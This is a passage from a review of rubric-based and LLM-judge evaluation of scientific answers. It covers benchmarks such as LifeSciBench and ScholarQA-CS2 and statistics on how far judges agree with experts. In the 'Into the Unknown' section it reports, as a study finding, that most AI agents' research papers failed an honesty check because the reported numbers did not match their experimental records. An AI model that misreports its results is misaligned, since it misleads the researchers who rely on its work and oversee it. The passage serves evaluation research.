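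A deduction lowers the score more than a missed merit worth the same number of points, because the formula subtracts it from the points earned without adding it to the points available. If the writer had worded the same fault as a merit ("the result can be interpreted") worth 10 points, the flawed plan would earn 23 of 35 points, or 66%, instead of 52%. Akyürek and colleagues also calculate an adjusted score that removes this difference, which they use to compare categories of criteria.

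A must-pass criterion is the most direct way to stop an answer from scoring well when it fails an essential requirement. Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, use one in a 250-question nuclear fusion benchmark from Los Alamos National Laboratory and Nvidia. For a numerical question, the value counts for 55% of the marks, the method 20%, units 15%, and assumptions and uncertainty 10%. A critical physics error limits the answer to 40%, even if the final number is right. A correct value with an invalid derivation gets at most 70%.

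Such limits increase the effect of the judge model's mistakes on the score. A judge that overlooked the control in the sound plan would take off four percentage points with equal weights, but would halve the score with the 40% limit. Radha and colleagues therefore use three judge models and apply the limit only if two of them find a critical error. Pairs of judges agreed about critical errors on 82% to 88% of answers. On one answer, Mistral's model gave full marks, while the other two correctly found a critical error and gave 40.

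The strictest rule, which requires an answer to meet every criterion, is even more sensitive to the judge's errors. If a judge gets 95% of its verdicts right and its errors are independent, it will pass a perfect answer on all 25 criteria only 28% of the time. But requiring only 90% of the criteria would pass the flawed plan and fail the sound one.

### LifeSciBench

In June 2026, OpenAI released *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), a benchmark that applies rubric scoring to biology research. It has 750 tasks by 173 scientists, all with doctorates and at least two years of work in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. The tasks range from analysing data and designing experiments to judging whether a laboratory result is likely to help patients. Just over half come with files, such as microscope images or gene sequences. The model may search the internet, but it gets only one attempt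 and cannot ask for clarification. The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, an average of 25 per task.

#### What one rubric rewards

One of the published tasks concerns Alzheimer's disease. Genetic evidence suggests that a less active form of PILRA, a protein on immune cells, protects people against the disease. In mice given human microglia, the brain's immune cells, an antibody that blocks PILRA reduced brain inflammation. The task is to judge whether this is enough evidence from living animals to support such an antibody as a treatment, and to identify the main limits of the mouse experiment.

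The rubric has 11 criteria worth a total of 72 points, and only 5 of those points are for concluding that the evidence is not enough. An answer that listed every limitation and then concluded that the evidence was enough would score 67 out of 72, or 93%. Few models would contradict themselves so plainly, but under these weights the conclusion barely affects the score.

Six of the 11 criteria, worth 36 points or exactly half the total, concern what PILRA does outside the brain. The writing guidelines allow this if each criterion captures a distinct aspect, and these arguably do. But an answer that overlooks the rest of the body will probably miss all six and score at most 50%, so in practice the six work much like a single criterion.

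#### How the team checked the tasks and the grader

Every task went through at least two rounds of expert review and an average of six automated checks. Reviewers made sure that the question asked for whatever the rubric rewarded. They also required either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among experts in the field.

A separate group of 453 reviewers, nearly all with doctorates, then rated the finished tasks. According to Liu, Ho and colleagues, 98.3% agreed that the tasks reflected realistic work and 96.6% that they were strong test items. The share who strongly agreed about realism is 86.8% in the preprint but 90.4% in OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026). These ratings are good evidence of content validity, but they don't show that the automated grader applies the rubrics correctly.

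To test that, the team had independent experts score a sample of answers with the same rubrics, then compared their scores with the automated ones. The preprint lists the statistics the team calculated, including the correlation and the pass/fail agreement, but doesn't report their values. It also doesn't name the grader. So readers can't tell how much the results would change if scientists did the marking.

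#### Partial credit and passing

A model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points.

| Model | Average score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 39.9% | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model specialised for the life sciences, earned well over half the points but passed little more than a third of the tasks. On 109 tasks, it averaged at least half the points but passed less than 20% of the time. Liu, Ho and colleagues explain that such answers often contain relevant evidence or sound steps but miss a required constraint, get a calculation wrong or never reach a usable decision.

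The choice of measure also changes how large an improvement looks. In relative terms, GPT-Rosalind's average score is 11% higher than GPT-5.5's, but its pass rate is 40% higher. A pass mark counts a rise from 68% to 72% as a success and ignores a much larger rise from 30% to 60%. The average treats every point alike, so it doesn't show whether an answer is a nearly finished analysis or a collection of true remarks.

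Models did worst on tasks that required exact output. GPT-Rosalind passed 14.8% of the numerical tasks and 71.1% of the scientific communication tasks, although there were only nine communication tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that stricter marking of exact answers may explain some of the gap.

Every model failed 171 of the tasks on every attempt. The preprint treats these failures as room for models to improve, and many of them probably are. But audits of closed-ended benchmarks found that faulty answer keys are concentrated among the questions that models fail, and rubrics can be faulty too. A second group of experts should therefore check the rubrics for these 171 tasks first.

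The preprint discloses that OpenAI has an interest in the results. OpenAI made three of the five models, including the winner, and the comparison leaves out Anthropic's models. Outside scientists wrote the rubrics, which limits the company's influence over what counts as a good answer. But OpenAI's team ran the grading, and restrictions on releasing the tasks may prevent others from repeating the grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone had the top score on 214 of the tasks, so the benchmark does not always favour OpenAI's models.

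### Do experts agree with the verdicts?

Akyürek and colleagues checked their judge models one criterion at a time. For 101 tasks, two experts and several judge models marked which criteria the answers of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had met. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small and inexpensive model, agreed with the experts at 0.60, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.54.

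Such checks follow the example of HealthBench, which compared its grader's judgments with those of physicians. Akyürek and colleagues report that experts in law and finance agreed more, both with each other and with judge models, than physicians did in HealthBench.

A cheap judge model can therefore apply a rubric about as consistently as a second expert, but 0.59 is not especially high for criteria that were supposed to be objective. This agreement also concerns only whether an answer met the criteria, so two graders could agree on all 25 criteria in the drug example and still rank the flawed plan first.

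#### When nobody knows the answer yet

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics on open research problems. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and stated what a successful one would have to achieve. AI agents (language models that can run programs and work through many steps unaided) received the original paper with its code and data, then had to carry out the research and write a new paper.

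The rubrics checked for completeness, scientific success and honesty, such as whether the reported numbers matched the experimental records. A paper had to meet every criterion to pass. None of the 135 papers did, and 114 failed the honesty check. The strongest agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 98% of the honesty criteria and 84% of the others. Average scores would have made the same work look close to success.

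Lee and colleagues then asked the scientists to read AI-written follow-ups to their papers without knowing which agent had produced them. The team split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms and checked whether each one appeared in the rubric's verdicts. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| What the scientists were assessing | Criticisms | Covered by a criterion | Judge model agreed |
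|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved its research goal | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Major weaknesses a peer reviewer would raise | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The rubrics reproduced every judgement about the goal. They reproduced 78% of the reviewers' criticisms, but only 48% of those about quality and impact. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The rubric had two criteria on this subject, and the judge model passed both because the paper compared its method with several earlier ones. The scientist accepted that the paper made these comparisons, but they did not support its argument.

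The perfect result for the first row is less impressive than it looks because no agent's paper met all the conditions for success. A judge that failed every paper would also have agreed with scientists who said the goal had not been reached. Because the study starts from criticisms, it also can't show how often the rubric faulted something the scientists found acceptable.

GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers as well as the other models'. The scientists read papers by three other models, so their check doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra scored its own papers too highly.

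### A different rubric for the same answers

*OmniVCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 6,077 questions about figures from published papers in cell biology. The strongest model on the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, seemed much worse at proposing hypotheses than at explaining mechanisms. It averaged 3.68 out of 5 for explaining a result, but only 2.76 for proposing a hypothesis that an experiment could test.

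The rubric for hypotheses was partly to blame. Its criteria included discussing competing explanations and reasons for rejecting them, but the questions contained no instruction to do so. Li and colleagues wrote a new rubric for judging whether a hypothesis fitted the observations, was plausible, and was specific enough to be proved wrong. Two new annotators then scored 72 existing answers from three models under both rubrics.

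On the answers with valid scores under both rubrics, agreement between the annotators, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.46 to 0.77. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose by 0.8 points with one annotator and 1.75 with the other, to about 4.8 out of 5. The three models stayed in the same order.

A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly and still mislead readers about how good they are. Readers of the original scores might have thought the best model was poor at proposing hypotheses, when it had mostly failed to volunteer a critique. However, the 72 answers came from only 24 questions, and it is unclear who scored them. Li and colleagues describe the annotators as cell biologists with doctorates, but also report a temperature setting for the scoring, which makes sense only for a language model.

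With the original rubric, the judge model also agreed less with human scorers on hypotheses. The rank correlation between its scores and the average of three human scorers was 0.91 for questions about what a figure showed but 0.71 for hypotheses (1 would mean the same order).

### Checklists or direct comparisons?

Evaluators can avoid choosing criteria by asking which of two answers is better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with rubric scoring, using 51 lawyers as judges. For each of 30 legal tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to write documents with excellent, good and intermediate analysis. The lawyers scored the documents for some tasks with rubrics written by legal experts, and for other tasks they chose the better document in each pair.

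Direct comparison recovered the intended order better than rubrics did. The lawyers preferred the higher-quality document in 66.9% of pairs and gave it the higher rubric score in 54.2%, with ties counted as half. Chance would give 50%. When the team combined all the lawyers' verdicts on each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric took 4.7. All eight judge models the team tried also did better with comparisons.

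In about three quarters of the cases, two documents of different quality earned the same points on a rubric criterion. When GPT-5.4 did the scoring, the better documents earned more points but also lost more to deductions, and removing the deductions made its rankings considerably more accurate.

These results probably overstate the advantage of comparisons. The instructions to Claude varied qualities such as nuance and willingness to take a position, which the rubrics may not have been written to measure. The better documents were also longer. After another experiment that reversed which document was longer, Yang and colleagues estimated that length accounted for about two thirds of the lawyers' preference beyond chance. Without the effect of length, the 66.9% would fall to roughly 56%, close to the rubrics' result. But some of the extra text may have made the documents better, and length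 may also have raised the rubric scores.

#### What a rubric adds

A rubric shows where an answer lost points, whereas a comparison only identifies the winner. In LifeSciBench, GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.5 by 8.6 percentage points on criteria about explaining mechanisms, but by only 0.1 points on criteria about producing sequences, constructs and similar outputs. This breakdown is useful to developers and to a biologist who needs a DNA construct. Anyone who disputes a score can point to the criterion that caused it, and experts can correct that criterion without rescoring everything.

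Rubrics also help graders notice specific failures that a general impression would hide. The Langley scientists, for example, found far more invented citation details once they had a checklist.

#### What a rubric misses

The same specificity can penalise a good answer the rubric's writer did not foresee. In one LifeSciBench task, the model must criticise a study of chemical marks on DNA. The rubric gives 10 of its 68 points for recommending one particular method of filtering out unreliable measurements. A model that recommended another sound method would lose those points.

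Rubrics also reward coverage. In another LifeSciBench task, models must name the one or two most promising treatments for a patient with cervical cancer, but the rubric gives points for naming five possible drug targets. A model that followed the instructions and discussed only its two best choices could score lower than one that mentioned all five. This incentive matters more when developers train models on rubric scores.

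Longer answers do not always score higher. In PRBench's finance tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with much shorter answers. Length affects the score less than whether an answer happens to contain the listed points, and a model can include them all without connecting them. Adding more criteria doesn't solve this, because it is hard to test how two parts of an argument relate by asking a yes-or-no question about either part. An evaluator can add a criterion for the argument as a whole, but the judge model then has to make the same broad judgement that the rubric was meant to avoid.

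### Experts or models as rubric writers

Expert-written rubrics take a lot of labor. OpenAI needed 173 scientists to write the rubrics for LifeSciBench, while a program like the one used for ScholarQA-CS2 could draft 750 rubrics in far less time.

Many researchers who train models with rubrics assume that a model given a reference answer can write a rubric nearly as good as an expert's. Yang and colleagues point out that the evidence for this comes from fields with unusually clear reference answers, and that the question is open where experts dispute the answer. Settling it would require scoring the same scientific answers with model-written and expert-written rubrics, then comparing both sets of scores with experts' overall verdicts.

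The corrections in *Into the Unknown* give some idea of what models get wrong. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics and task descriptions from the scientists' notes, and the scientists then made 112 edits. Some corrected the science, and others relaxed criteria that were too narrow. One draft criterion for a model of the forces between atoms required a particular software setting, which the scientist replaced with the underlying physical condition, that an isolated atom has zero energy. Another criterion required improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions, and the edit changed this to a large improvement on at least four.

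A judge model could have applied all of these draft criteria consistently, so checking whether graders agreed would not have exposed the problems. Only someone who knew the physics could see that the software setting was incidental.

Editing a draft rubric takes less work than writing one, but scientists may correct the bad criteria without noticing that others are missing. Lee and colleagues suggest adding criteria later, based on scientists' criticisms of finished papers, which would fill some of these gaps.

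Having experts write a rubric doesn't guarantee that it's sound either. Independent experts who reviewed PRBench's criteria accepted 93.9% of them. A typical PRBench rubric has about 17 criteria, so if the disputed 6.1% were spread at random, about two thirds of the rubrics would contain at least one criterion that another expert rejected.

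## How closely automated scores agree with experts

Scientists may prefer different answers from the ones a benchmark scores highest, even when its rubrics are sound and its judge model applies them consistently. Researchers check for this with a meta-evaluation and tend to report the result as one number, such as 52% agreement or a correlation of 0.59. How to interpret that number depends on which systems they compared, what they asked the experts, and how much the experts agreed with each other.

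### The ScholarQA-CS2 study

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, examined its own literature benchmark in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. ScholarQA-CS2 gives each report the average of four scores. Answer recall measures coverage of the necessary points, and answer relevance measures how much of the report stays on topic. The other two concern citations:

- **Citation precision:** the share of its citations that at least partly support their claims.
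- **Citation recall:** the share of its claims that the citations fully support.

The judge model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive Google model from 2025.

The team hired five annotators through the freelance platform Upwork, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. For each question, an annotator read reports from three systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes, or 90 when the annotator also scored each quality separately. The team converted each set of medals into three pairwise judgments and compared these with the benchmark's scores.

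| Setting | Questions | Who judged | What they judged | Pairwise judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random** | 200 from the benchmark | Two annotators per question | Overall preference | 600 |
| **Near-expert** | 20 that annotators picked as close to their field | One of the four computer scientists | Each metric, then overall preference | 60 |
| **Deep-expert** | 25 that annotators wrote about topics they knew intimately | The question's author | Each metric, then overall preference | 75 |

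In the random setting, the benchmark agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, and the experts agreed with each other on 55.0%. Kendall's tau-b was 0.25 at the instance level and 0.40 at the system level. The final rankings show where the two sides differed:

| System | Experts' rank | Benchmark's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute's system | 1 | 1 |
| Small model trained on the institute's data | 2 | 3 |
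| OpenAI Deep Research | 3 | 5 |
| Storm | 4 | 4 |
| Elicit | 5 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 6 |

Elicit, a commercial research assistant, accounts for most of the mismatch. Without it, the system-level tau-b rises to 0.70. The team converted every report to the same format to hide stylistic differences, and suspects this made Elicit's reports harder to read. This explanation is plausible, but the team excluded Elicit only after seeing the disagreement.

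Six systems are also too few to show that a ranking is good. The two rankings agree on the order of 11 of the 15 pairs of systems, and a random ordering would agree on at least that many about 14% of the time.

When the team repeated the analysis with several newer or larger models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as judges, agreement with the experts stayed between 51% and 57%. The judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.92, so the judges probably shared many errors, which averaging their scores would not remove.

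### Right rankings from nearly random verdicts

System-level agreement can be excellent even if the judge has no idea which answer is better on a given question. Suppose that experts prefer system A to system B on 60% of questions. A judge model also prefers A on 60%, but independently, so the experts' verdict on a question does not help to predict the judge's. Over 200 questions, the expected result is:

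| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts prefer A** | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| **Experts prefer B** | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| **Total** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

They agree on 104 questions, or 52%. That is exactly the agreement that chance would produce with these totals, so Cohen's kappa is zero.

The ranking is still almost certain to be right. A should win about 120 of the 200 questions, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 7. It fails to come first only if it wins 100 or fewer, which is nearly three standard deviations below 120. The experts and the judge therefore each rank A first more than 99% of the time.

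Such a judge could help a laboratory choose between the two systems, but it would not help a scientist decide which of two particular answers to trust. It might also rank other systems incorrectly. If experts prefer A because its answers are accurate, but the judge scores A higher because its answers are long, the judge will underrate a system whose answers are accurate and short.

### Ties and similar systems

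The ScholarQA-CS2 judge does better than the judge in this example, partly because 51.6% agreement is further above chance than it looks. The experts could declare ties, so there were three possible verdicts. If two graders each declared a tie on a fifth of the pairs and otherwise chose at random, they would agree on 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.4² = 36% of pairs.

Ties also make the experts seem more divided than they were. The team counted a pair as a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. According to the paper, giving half credit in these cases raises the experts' agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. This cannot be right, because half credit for all of the remaining 45% of pairs would raise it only to 77.5%. Full credit could produce the published figure, in which case the experts would have picked opposite winners on only 17% of pairs.

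The choice of systems matters even more:

| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Benchmark with experts |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| All except Elicit | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

When one system is clearly better than the other, the benchmark agrees with an expert more often than a second expert does. When it compares the two best systems, it agrees with experts only slightly more often than chance. This is a serious limitation for developers, who mostly need to compare good systems with slightly better ones. This difference also means that researchers can raise their benchmark's agreement figure by including a weak system.

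Figures from different benchmarks are hard to compare for the same reason. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* lists the ResearchQA benchmark, whose makers reported 84% agreement between experts and 75% between the judge and experts. The gap between the three systems they compared may have been wider.

### Asking about each quality separately

In the two smaller settings, the annotators also scored the qualities that the benchmark measures. The table shows how often each automated metric agreed with an annotator's overall preference, and how often it agreed with the same annotator's verdict on the quality the metric measures.

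| Metric | Near-experts: overall preference | Near-experts: same quality | Deep experts: overall preference | Deep experts: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

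Answer recall agreed with only a quarter of the experts' overall preferences, but with 58% to 60% of their verdicts on coverage. It measures coverage moderately well, but coverage apparently had little effect on which report these experts liked best. A developer who had only the overall preferences might have discarded the metric as broken. The team therefore recommends using overall preferences only to check rankings of systems, and checking a metric for a specific quality by asking experts about that quality.

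The citation scores improved less, partly because each annotator chose which claims to check and often picked different ones from the judge. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. For 69% of the claims, they agreed with the judge on whether the citations fully supported the claim.

In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. These figures imply that the judge's pass rate was about 22 percentage points higher than the researchers', so the citation score probably overstates the share of well-supported claims.

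### Near-experts and the people who wrote the questions

The benchmark's overall score matched the near-experts' preferences more often than the deep experts' (65.0% against 57.3%), and tau-b was also higher for the near-experts (0.50 against 0.25). The team concludes that a judge model can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but cannot yet replace someone who knows the topic intimately. This fits the Langley study, in which scientists noticed omissions in answers about papers they had written themselves.

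The samples are too small to support the conclusion. The percentages come from 39 of 60 pairs and 43 of 75. Even if all the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −9 to +24 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because each question supplies three overlapping pairs. The team would need roughly 600 pairs in each setting, or about 200 questions, to detect a difference of this size reliably.

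The separate metrics give mixed evidence. Tau-b was lower with deep experts for all four, but percentage agreement was higher for three of them.

The deep-expert setting also added the mathematician, used questions written for the study, and replaced Elicit with another system, Falcon, because the team had lost access to Elicit. Elicit was the most disputed system, so removing it might be expected to raise agreement, and the replacement does not obviously explain the drop.

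A second follow-up gives the team's interpretation some support. Annotators re-examined 151 passages in 20 reports where they had disagreed with the judge about relevance, and they saw the judge's reasoning where it was available. Near-experts and deep experts each kept their original verdict in only 15% to 17% of cases. Near-experts more often switched to the judge's view, while deep experts more often called the disagreement subjective. This difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treated the 151 passages as independent even though only a handful of people judged them.

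Deep experts are probably harder to match, but this study does not show how much harder. It also suggests a problem with using near-experts as the standard, since some of their verdicts change after they read a plausible argument.

### Is it enough to agree as well as another expert?

Many researchers consider a judge model validated if it agrees with experts as closely as the experts agree with each other. Liu and colleagues defend their judge of research ideas on this basis, because its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59 and the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57. This standard is lower than it sounds, because experts make errors. A perfect judge would make none, so it should agree with an expert more closely than another expert does.

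Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives how much better. Suppose that an expert's score is the sum of a judgement that all the experts share and an individual error:

score = shared judgement + error

If the errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between two experts is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the shared judgement:

r = variance of shared judgement / (variance of shared judgement + variance of error)

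A perfect judge would return the judgement that experts share. Its scores would correlate with one expert's at √r, where r is the correlation between two experts' scores. With r = 0.57, that is about 0.75.

The target also matters. Averaging several experts cancels some of their errors, so any competent judge will correlate better with the average than with one person. For r = 0.57, the formula implies:

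| | Correlation with one expert | Correlation with the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| **Another expert** | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| **A perfect judge** | 0.75 | 0.89 |

If the 0.59 correlation is with individual experts' scores, the automated judge agrees with them about as well as another expert would, though far from perfectly. If the correlation is with the average of the three experts' scores, the judge agrees less well than a fourth expert would.

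The same reasoning applies to choices between two reports. If two experts agree on 55.0% of pairs with ties allowed, a judge that always gave the experts' most common verdict could match a single expert on as many as 71%. The ScholarQA-CS2 judge matches experts on 51.6% of pairs, which is close to the rate at which experts agree with each other but may be nearly 20 points below the highest rate a judge could reach.

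Artiles and colleagues found a judge that seems much closer to its ceiling. Five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports and agreed with each other 58% of the time, which puts the ceiling at 70%. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, but with only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%.

#### A fair human baseline

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, show that the wrong comparison can make an automated judge look better than it is. They reanalysed three software engineering studies in which people had rated code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. The usual method compares the judge with the raters' pooled verdict but compares the raters with each other one by one. He, Shan and colleagues instead compared each rater with the pooled verdict of the others. Measured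 this way, the best judge from each original study did worse than a person. Using three newer models as judges, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve the results.

Human agreement is bound to be low on the most disputed items, because researchers select them for disagreement among the raters. This may explain why some automated judges had seemed to beat people on these items. For one such result, on code summaries, He and colleagues replaced the judge with a held-out human and found the same apparent advantage.

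*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces a statistical test for comparing a language model with human annotators. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether the model or the omitted annotator agrees more closely with the others. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the annotators. The threshold allows for the cost of human work, so a model can pass even if it is slightly worse than a person.

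The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. It could not have been used in the near-expert and deep-expert settings, which had one annotator per question and no more than 25 questions. A later version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), does not need the same annotators to rate every item. In trials with 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in about half of the set-ups, and the task had the largest effect on whether they passed.

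Judge models do best on tasks with definite criteria. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts and several judge models assessed proposed laws for validity, structure and signs of memorisation. The judge models agreed with individual experts at kappas of 0.66 to 0.88, and pairs of experts agreed at 0.62 to 0.91. The two ranges are comparable because both measure agreement with a single expert.

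A judge model's correlation with experts is hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts agree with each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that reported such correlations and found a median of 0.69. If two experts' scores correlated at 0.5, the highest correlation a judge could reach would be 0.71, so 0.69 would be almost perfect. If the experts correlated at 0.9, the ceiling would be 0.95 and 0.69 would be mediocre.

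#### Beating human agreement

The largest comparison of judge models with scientists shows both how weak a judge can be and that human agreement is no upper limit.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists who had posted preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the puzzles in their papers. More than 5,000 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

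The three judge models' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on every quality. The models, all from 2025, scored nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists gave weak ones low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped.

Bao and colleagues then trained a small model on the scientists' own preferences. In 69% of pairs, it picked the hypothesis that a biologist considered more novel. For comparison, they calculated that independent peer reviewers at 46 conferences agreed 61.0% of the time on which of two submissions was better. The reviewers were different people judging different material, so the comparison is loose. Still, a model that has learned the preferences many experts share can predict one expert's choice better than a colleague can.

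### When the experts share an error

The square-root formula assumes that experts' errors are independent. If they all overlook the same invented references, as most of the Langley scientists did at first, the formula counts the oversight as part of their shared judgement. Cumlin checked the formula by splitting existing groups of raters in half. On a set of 4,974 speech recordings, it predicted the correlation between the halves almost exactly (0.798 against 0.801), but this check cannot reveal errors that both halves make.

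*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) gives an example of how much a judge model's agreement with human ratings can depend on who the raters are. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. One judge model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

Each crowdworker agreed well with the rest of the group, so they were not answering at random. For coherence, the reliability of the group's average rating was 0.83, slightly higher than the experts' 0.79. But the crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article and hardly at all with the program that summarised it, so they were useless for ranking the programs. A ceiling calculated from the crowdworkers' agreement would not have revealed this problem.

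The experts' agreement is also less impressive than it looks. They rated the summaries twice, and in the second round they could see each other's first scores. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Some may have corrected real mistakes, but their final scores were no longer independent, so the formula does not strictly apply to them.

### When experts disagree and nobody is wrong

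Experts sometimes disagree without either being wrong, although the discussion so far has treated all disagreement as error around one correct judgement. In the SciArena study, experts who voted again agreed with their own earlier choices more often than a second expert agreed with them. Carelessness would have made them inconsistent with themselves as well, so much of the disagreement must reflect stable differences between people.

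The annotators of ScholarQA-CS2 differed in a similar way. One annotator's preferences most closely followed their own verdicts on relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Suppose report A covers 90% of the necessary points and supports 60% of its claims, and report B does the reverse. An expert who puts 70% of the weight on coverage and the rest on support scores A at 0.81 and B at 0.69. An expert who puts 70% on support gets the opposite result, so the two can prefer different reports without either misreading them.

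With equal weights, each report scores 0.75. Neither expert thinks the reports are equally good, so a judge model that reproduced this tie would disagree with both. Equal weights are also a value judgement. Two of ScholarQA-CS2's four metrics concern citations, so citations make up half of the score. That may suit a physician checking a treatment better than a student looking for an overview.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes real differences in interpretation from lapses of attention and from the effect of forcing people to choose one rating. If ten experts all consider both "adequate" and "inadequate" defensible for a report, and six choose "adequate" when they have to pick one, the usual method treats "adequate" as the correct answer. It then marks a judge wrong for choosing "inadequate", although none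 of the experts would object.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to select every rating they find reasonable. In their test on toxic online comments, the judge model chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by theirs. Nobody has shown that the loss would be as large for scientific answers, but the deep experts called many disagreements subjective, which suggests that the problem exists there too.

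Some verdicts would still be unacceptable under this method. An expert who values readability over references can still like a report that cites a nonexistent paper, but cannot reasonably call the citation correct. A benchmark can score such errors by one standard for everyone. For coverage and length, it can publish separate scores and let readers decide how much weight to give each.

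## Combining many cheap scores with a few expert judgements

Evaluators can have a judge model score every answer, ask experts to label a small random sample, and use the sample to correct the judge's average. The correction works even if the judge is biased. Evaluators need fewer expert labels when the judge's scores closely follow the experts', but the reduction is small for the strongest models.

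### What an expert's time costs

The annotators in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* earned an average of $31 an hour. At that rate, having them read and rank three reports cost about $25. Having them also score each quality separately raised the cost to about $47, and those separate scores showed which of the benchmark's metrics worked.

Judge models are much cheaper than experts. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judge models applied rubrics to three systems' reports on 65 research questions, and the 5,586 verdicts on single criteria cost $130.06. Grading a report cost roughly $0.10 with Gemini 3 Flash and $0.57 with the other judge. The experts cost between 14 and 90 times as much per report as the judge models.

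Some scientific work is expensive even for a model to grade. *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether AI systems can reproduce machine learning papers, and its judge model checks each submission against a long list of requirements. Grading one submission cost about $66.

Benchmark makers sometimes reduce the expert work by checking the automated judge on very few answers. *ResearcherBench* (2025) chose a judge that cost $0.13 per evaluation after comparing it with experts on only ten answers.

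### Why more scores don't remove bias

Averaging over more answers reduces random error, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out, but it doesn't reduce bias. If experts would pass 70% of a model's answers and a lenient judge passes 80%, the judge's average is 10 percentage points too high however many answers it scores. Its standard error is 4 points on 100 answers and 0.4 points on 10,000. The larger sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 81%, which is narrow but doesn't include the experts' 70%.

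In practice, judge models often make more errors in one direction than the other. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), a benchmark of research plans, every judge model wrongly passed criteria more often than it wrongly failed them.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured how bias affects confidence intervals. They repeatedly sampled machine translation data in which people had scored every translation, so the true differences between systems were known. The 95% intervals based on one judge model's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

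A judge that was equally lenient with every model would still rank them correctly, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge whose bias depends on the model can get the ranking badly wrong. For example, a judge might mark yes/no questions by its own answers, 80% of which are right. Two better models also get those 80% right, and model A reaches 85% overall while model B reaches 95%. Because each question has only two possible answers, a model and the judge agree whenever both are wrong, and the judge marks the model's answer as correct. The judge therefore gives A 80% + 15% = 95% and B 80% + 5% = 85%, which reverses the ranking.

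An automated judge that agrees with experts on 90% of each model's answers can still rank two models in the wrong order, because it may score one 10 points too high and the other 10 points too low. Without further assumptions, the order is certain to be right only if their scores differ by more than 20 points.

### The correction, step by step

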